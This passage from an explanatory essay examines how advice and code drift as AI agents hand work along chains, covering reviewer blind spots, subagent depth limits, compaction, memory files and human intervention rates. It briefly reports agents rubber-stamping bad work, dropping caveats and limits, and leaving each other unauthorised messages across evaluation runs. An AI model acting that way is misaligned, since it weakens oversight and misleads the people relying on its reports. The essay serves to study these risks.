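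Changing the type of reviewer may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated grader and found that both tended to be wrong on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, because of such shared errors, a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own supplier. Agents also fail as reviewers for simpler reasons. Some of Shen and colleagues' software agents approved bad work without much scrutiny, and the agents in Krishnan's simulated company had the decisive evidence but didn't use it.

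When reviewers share a blind spot, a chain drifts more than their average detection rate suggests. Suppose half of all new tilts are obvious, such as a deleted warning, and half are subtle, such as a warning moved to an appendix. At each handoff, reviewers restore 20.5 per cent of the reports with an obvious tilt but only 0.5 per cent of those with a subtle one, an average of 10.5 per cent for newly tilted reports. With a uniform return rate of 10.5 per cent, the tilted share was only 16 per cent. Here it is 67 per cent, and nearly all of those tilts are subtle ones, which build up because reviewers so rarely correct them.

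### Qualities that nobody measures

A tilt can also build up in a quality that no reviewer checks. This is easy to see in software, because researchers can measure properties of a program that its tests don't cover. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 coding agents 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent received new requirements and the code from the stage before, but not the earlier conversation, so the code served as the message in a relay chain.

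Orlanski and colleagues ran hidden tests and also measured two aspects of the code's quality: the share of redundant lines, and what they call erosion, the share of the program's complexity in functions that were already highly complex. Such functions are hard for the next programmer to change. Erosion increased in 77 per cent of runs and redundancy in 75.5 per cent. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept adding cases to it instead of reorganizing it. Erosion also increased in 53 per cent of the human projects they examined, but typically about a fifth as fast.

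This is one of the clearest examples of drift in actual work, with many small edits pushing in the same direction. Instructions to avoid sloppy code gave the agents a much better start, but the code generally kept deteriorating at about the same rate. The agents never saw their test results, so the experiment can't show whether feedback would have slowed the decline. However, the tests checked only what the program did, and a badly organized program can still do the right thing. Comparing this code with what the same agents produce when they write the whole program at once from the final requirements would show how much of the problem comes from the handoffs.

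Developers can similarly overlook a decline in the agents themselves. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen Code CLI, a coding tool whose developers maintain more than 300 automated tests. None of the tests measured how well the agent solved typical programming problems, and some releases that made the agent less effective or less efficient passed them all.

Tests also leave agents free to choose among solutions that pass. A compliance reviewer at the consultancy might check that the figures match the loan records, that the sources exist and that the plan is legal. A plan to hold lending steady and a plan to expand it could both pass. The review would then leave the tilting and return rates unchanged, and the agents' lean would decide between the plans.

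Software developers can at least write a new test once they notice a problem. The test passes or fails within minutes, however persuasively an agent describes its code, and developers can run it after every handoff. Such tests are rarely possible for strategy advice. Its results take months or years to appear, and the bank sees only the results of the plan it followed. If the bank expands lending and defaults rise, the economy may be to blame, and if it holds back, nobody finds out how the loans it didn't make would have performed.

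Some parts of the advice allow quick checks. A program could compare the stated default rate with the bank's records at every handoff, and an agent holding the first memo could confirm that the latest draft still includes the advice to find out why borrowers are defaulting before lending more. But someone has to decide in advance that this condition matters. The consultancy has no record or early result against which to check the overall balance between growth and caution, so it would have to rely on its reviewers' opinions or ask the client.

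## How long are the chains in practice?

If no check covers the balance between growth and caution in the bank's advice, the drift depends on how many times agents rewrite that advice and how much they change it each time. In the original two-state example, where the time scale is 40 handoffs, only about 10 per cent of reports are tilted after five handoffs, compared with 51 per cent after 40. If real organizations rarely hand anything on more than a few times, drift may be unimportant in practice.

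### Counting the rewrites

The number of agents is a poor guide to the length of a chain. Suppose a coordinator sends a hundred agents to search the loan records of a hundred branches, then writes one report from their findings. Each branch's default rate goes through two rewrites, one by the agent that finds it and one by the coordinator. Adding more agents would not make the chains longer, although the coordinator would have to leave out more of what each one found. If the same hundred agents worked in a line, each with only the previous summary, a figure from the first agent would go through a hundred rewrites.

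Two statements in the same report can also differ in how many agents have rewritten them since they were last checked against a source. Suppose the sixth of ten agents corrects the draft against the client's brief. Only the last four agents rewrite the client's request after that check. But the brief doesn't mention the rising defaults, which the first agent found on the web, so all ten agents rewrite that warning without a check. A company that wants to know how far its caveats could drift has to trace each caveat separately.

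An agent can also have access to the source and not use it, as happened in Krishnan's simulated company. Restarting the count at every agent that can see the source therefore gives only the chain's minimum length. A developer could estimate the length better by planting errors in drafts and checking how often agents with access to the source remove them.

Loops can make a chain longer than its number of agents suggests. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps rejecting answers that were already good enough, so the other agents keep revising them. Ten such rounds would add ten rewrites without adding an agent. The researchers also gave a five-role system a supervisor that could see the overall goal. An untrained supervisor made the results worse, while one trained for the job improved them by 5.34 points. So a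 supervisor that can see the original goal doesn't reliably reset the chain's length to zero.

### Limits on nested delegation

Many agent products let an agent start subagents, which can sometimes start subagents of their own. Each agent writes a task for the one below it and later summarizes the results for the one above. With *D* layers of subagents, a request can go through *D* rewrites on the way down, and the results can go through *D* + 1 on the way back, including the main agent's final answer.

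These products have different depth limits. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a default of one layer for its coding agent, Codex. Cursor's *Subagents* gives a maximum of two for Cursor, a rival coding tool. Anthropic sets a default of three for its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a maximum of five. The last column of the table shows what these depths would mean at the rates in the two-state example.

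| Product | Layers of subagents | Rewrites, down and back | Tilted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 default | 1 | 3 | 6% |
| Cursor, November 2026 | 2 | 5 | 10% |
| Claude Code, November 2026 default | 3 | 7 | 13% |
| OpenClaw, September 2026 default | 5 | 11 | 19% |

Even the deepest of these is well short of 40. The main agent still has the user's request when it writes the final answer, so it can correct a task that changed as it was passed down. It is less able to correct a finding from the bottom layer. In OpenClaw, each parent receives announcements only from its direct children and combines their reports before announcing the result upward.

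These limits are settings, and companies change them. *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*, a newsletter article by rickhigh, quotes release notes saying that Claude Code originally allowed five levels. The default is now three, and users can adjust it. OpenAI warned in June that deeper nesting in Codex would raise costs and make its behaviour less predictable, but by September OpenAI's list of settings included a cap on how many agents run at once and none on depth. In November, OpenAI said that developers who build directly on its models face no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents. But it advises them to prefer a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, which is the kind of work that would form a long chain.

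Where a user writes an instruction can matter as much as the depth. A Claude Code subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation and works from a task that its parent wrote, but most subagents also load the project's instruction files. If the bank's rule against new lending before the branch review is in one of those files, it reaches these subagents word for word at any depth. If the user only typed it into the conversation, every parent on the way down has to pass it on. (Two built-in subagents, for searching and planning, skip the files, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that these must follow.)

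### How often people step in

Most deployed agents seem to work in short stretches. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A step can be a search or a calculation by the same agent, so ten steps probably contain fewer than ten handoffs. But the survey is more than a year old, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it probably over-represents people in their own professional networks.

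Newer reports also describe frequent human intervention. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of a company's own product, an average request took 7.8 cycles of work by agents and people and 2.9 human interventions, or about one intervention for every 2.7 cycles. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks. Of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, 76 per cent moved forward because a person intervened, and 23 per cent because the agents recovered by themselves. The most common kind of help was adding context or clarifying what the person wanted, which happened in 35 per cent of tasks. Such help can restart the count, because it brings the original request back into the work.

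But participants could recall only the difficulties they had noticed, and a missing caveat may not cause any. The same report found that 96 per cent of the agents' main outputs entered the finished work in some form, more than half of them after substantial revision, so a slant the person overlooked could easily have entered it too.

People are also less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks sent through its public service, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones. In Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier, though the figure then fell somewhat. Anthropic's staff intervened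 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December.

Nobody seems to have published the number that matters, which is how often deployed agents rewrite a piece of information before someone compares it with its source. Steps, cycles and minutes are rough substitutes for it. A person who approves an action without looking at the brief appears in these statistics as oversight but doesn't shorten the chain.

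### Chains inside a single agent

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long conversation fills the window, many products replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. The agent then continues from the summary, much as a new agent would. So even if developers follow OpenAI's advice to keep dependent steps in one agent, which avoids handoffs between agents, a long task may still involve handoffs through these summaries.

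Claude Code lets users choose when a subagent compacts its context into a summary, from 100,000 to 1 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At a setting of 200,000, an agent that worked through 8 million tokens would compact about 40 times. If each summary replaced the last, a caveat from the start would be rewritten about 40 times, although the user would see only one agent. Saving the brief in a file would help only if the agent reopened it.

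*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a small error in which agents lost track, after compaction, of what they had already done. In five runs, agents carried out research projects without advice from people, working for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft. A management agent sent only fixed messages, including 14 that restarted work after an interruption. In three runs, after compaction, the research agent responded again to an old restart message as though it had just arrived, and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds before its deadline. One agent noticed the error and withdrew the extension. All three errors gave the agent more time, but a repeated restart message could presumably have had no other effect, so they aren't evidence of a lean toward taking more time.

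Memory files can link tasks that are weeks apart. Claude Code can give a subagent a folder that lasts from one conversation to the next. The subagent starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file, whichever is shorter, and has instructions to trim the file if it exceeds that limit. An agent that updated its memory every working day would make 40 updates in eight weeks, though it might rewrite any one line fewer times, because an agent editing a file leaves most of it alone. A new client's brief would restart the chain for that client's request, but a remembered lesson, such as "clients prefer proposals that lead with growth", could carry over from project to project and become a little more general each time.

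Agents can also pass information through ordinary files. In one of OpenAI's services, a coordinator and its subagents share a file system. When a later agent reads an earlier agent's analysis, it continues the chain, even though this step wouldn't count toward any limit on delegation. Anderson describes incidents in which agents left messages for one another in shared places without permission, in one case across separate evaluation runs.

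### Two thousand sessions on one compiler

The clearest example of a long chain is a software project that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

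Each session began without memory of earlier ones, and the agents kept progress notes for later sessions. Two thousand sessions across 16 agents comes to about 125 each. If every session rewrote the notes it inherited, a statement in them could go through about 125 rewrites, three times the time scale in the bank example.

Other parts of the project had much shorter chains. Every session started from the same prompt, so the agents never had to pass on the overall goal through their notes. They could also run their code against existing test suites and compare its results with those of GCC, an established compiler. A false note that a feature worked would probably not have lasted long once a test of that feature failed. Late in the project, new features still often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests.

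The tests didn't cover how well the agents organized the code. Carlini judged its quality reasonable but well below what an expert would write. A single judgment at the end can't show whether the quality declined along the way, as it did in Orlanski and colleagues' much shorter chains. The agents kept their work under version control, so someone could check by applying the same measures of redundancy and erosion to successive versions.

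### How many handoffs are enough?

The figure of 40 comes from one invented pair of rates. More than half of the reports would be tilted after four handoffs if both rates were ten times higher, but only after 392 if they were ten times lower. Actual rates vary even more. In Zeng's free-prose chains, the strong model lost about 0.08 percentage points of accuracy per handoff, which suggests a time scale of more than a thousand handoffs. In Ma and colleagues' simulated sales, 94 per cent of summaries misstated the manager's doubt after just one handoff.

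A lean that shows up often makes a short chain dangerous, but it is also easy to find. Suppose agents never restore a lost caveat. The table shows how often each agent would have to drop the caveat for half of the reports to lose it by the end of the chain. It also shows how many times a tester would have to try a single agent to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it drop the caveat at least once.

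| Handoffs | Rate at which each agent drops the caveat | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.4% | 31 |
| 40 | 1.7% | 173 |
| 125 | 0.55% | 541 |

The number of trials is always a little more than four times the number of handoffs. If agents sometimes restored the caveat, they would have to drop it more often to have the same effect, and the tester would need fewer trials. This assumes that the tester knows which caveat to watch and gives the agent realistic reports.

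The objection that chains are too short therefore seems right for most agents in use today. A disposition can skew half of the reports within seven rewrites only if it is strong enough to show up in a few dozen trials of one agent. Short chains can still do serious harm, as the lost limits in Xu and colleagues' office tasks showed, but the harm comes from strong dispositions or a bad division of work.

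The objection fails for projects like the compiler, where the chain is already long enough and the protection comes from tests and rereading the prompt. So far, agents have worked mostly where such tests are available. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic examined in early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. If agents ran a consultancy for two weeks in the same way, with each session continuing from the last one's notes, the chains would be just as long, but there would be few tests of the agents' advice.

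Delegation between companies could lengthen chains further, because one product's limit on layers of delegation may not count the layers inside another product. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that as chains grow, small misunderstandings of what the user wanted could spread quickly if each agent carries out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person. A simpler precaution is to store the client's brief and the first findings word for word, and reload them after every compaction and at the start of every session. If the agents compared their work with these texts, the effective chain would stay short however long the project ran.
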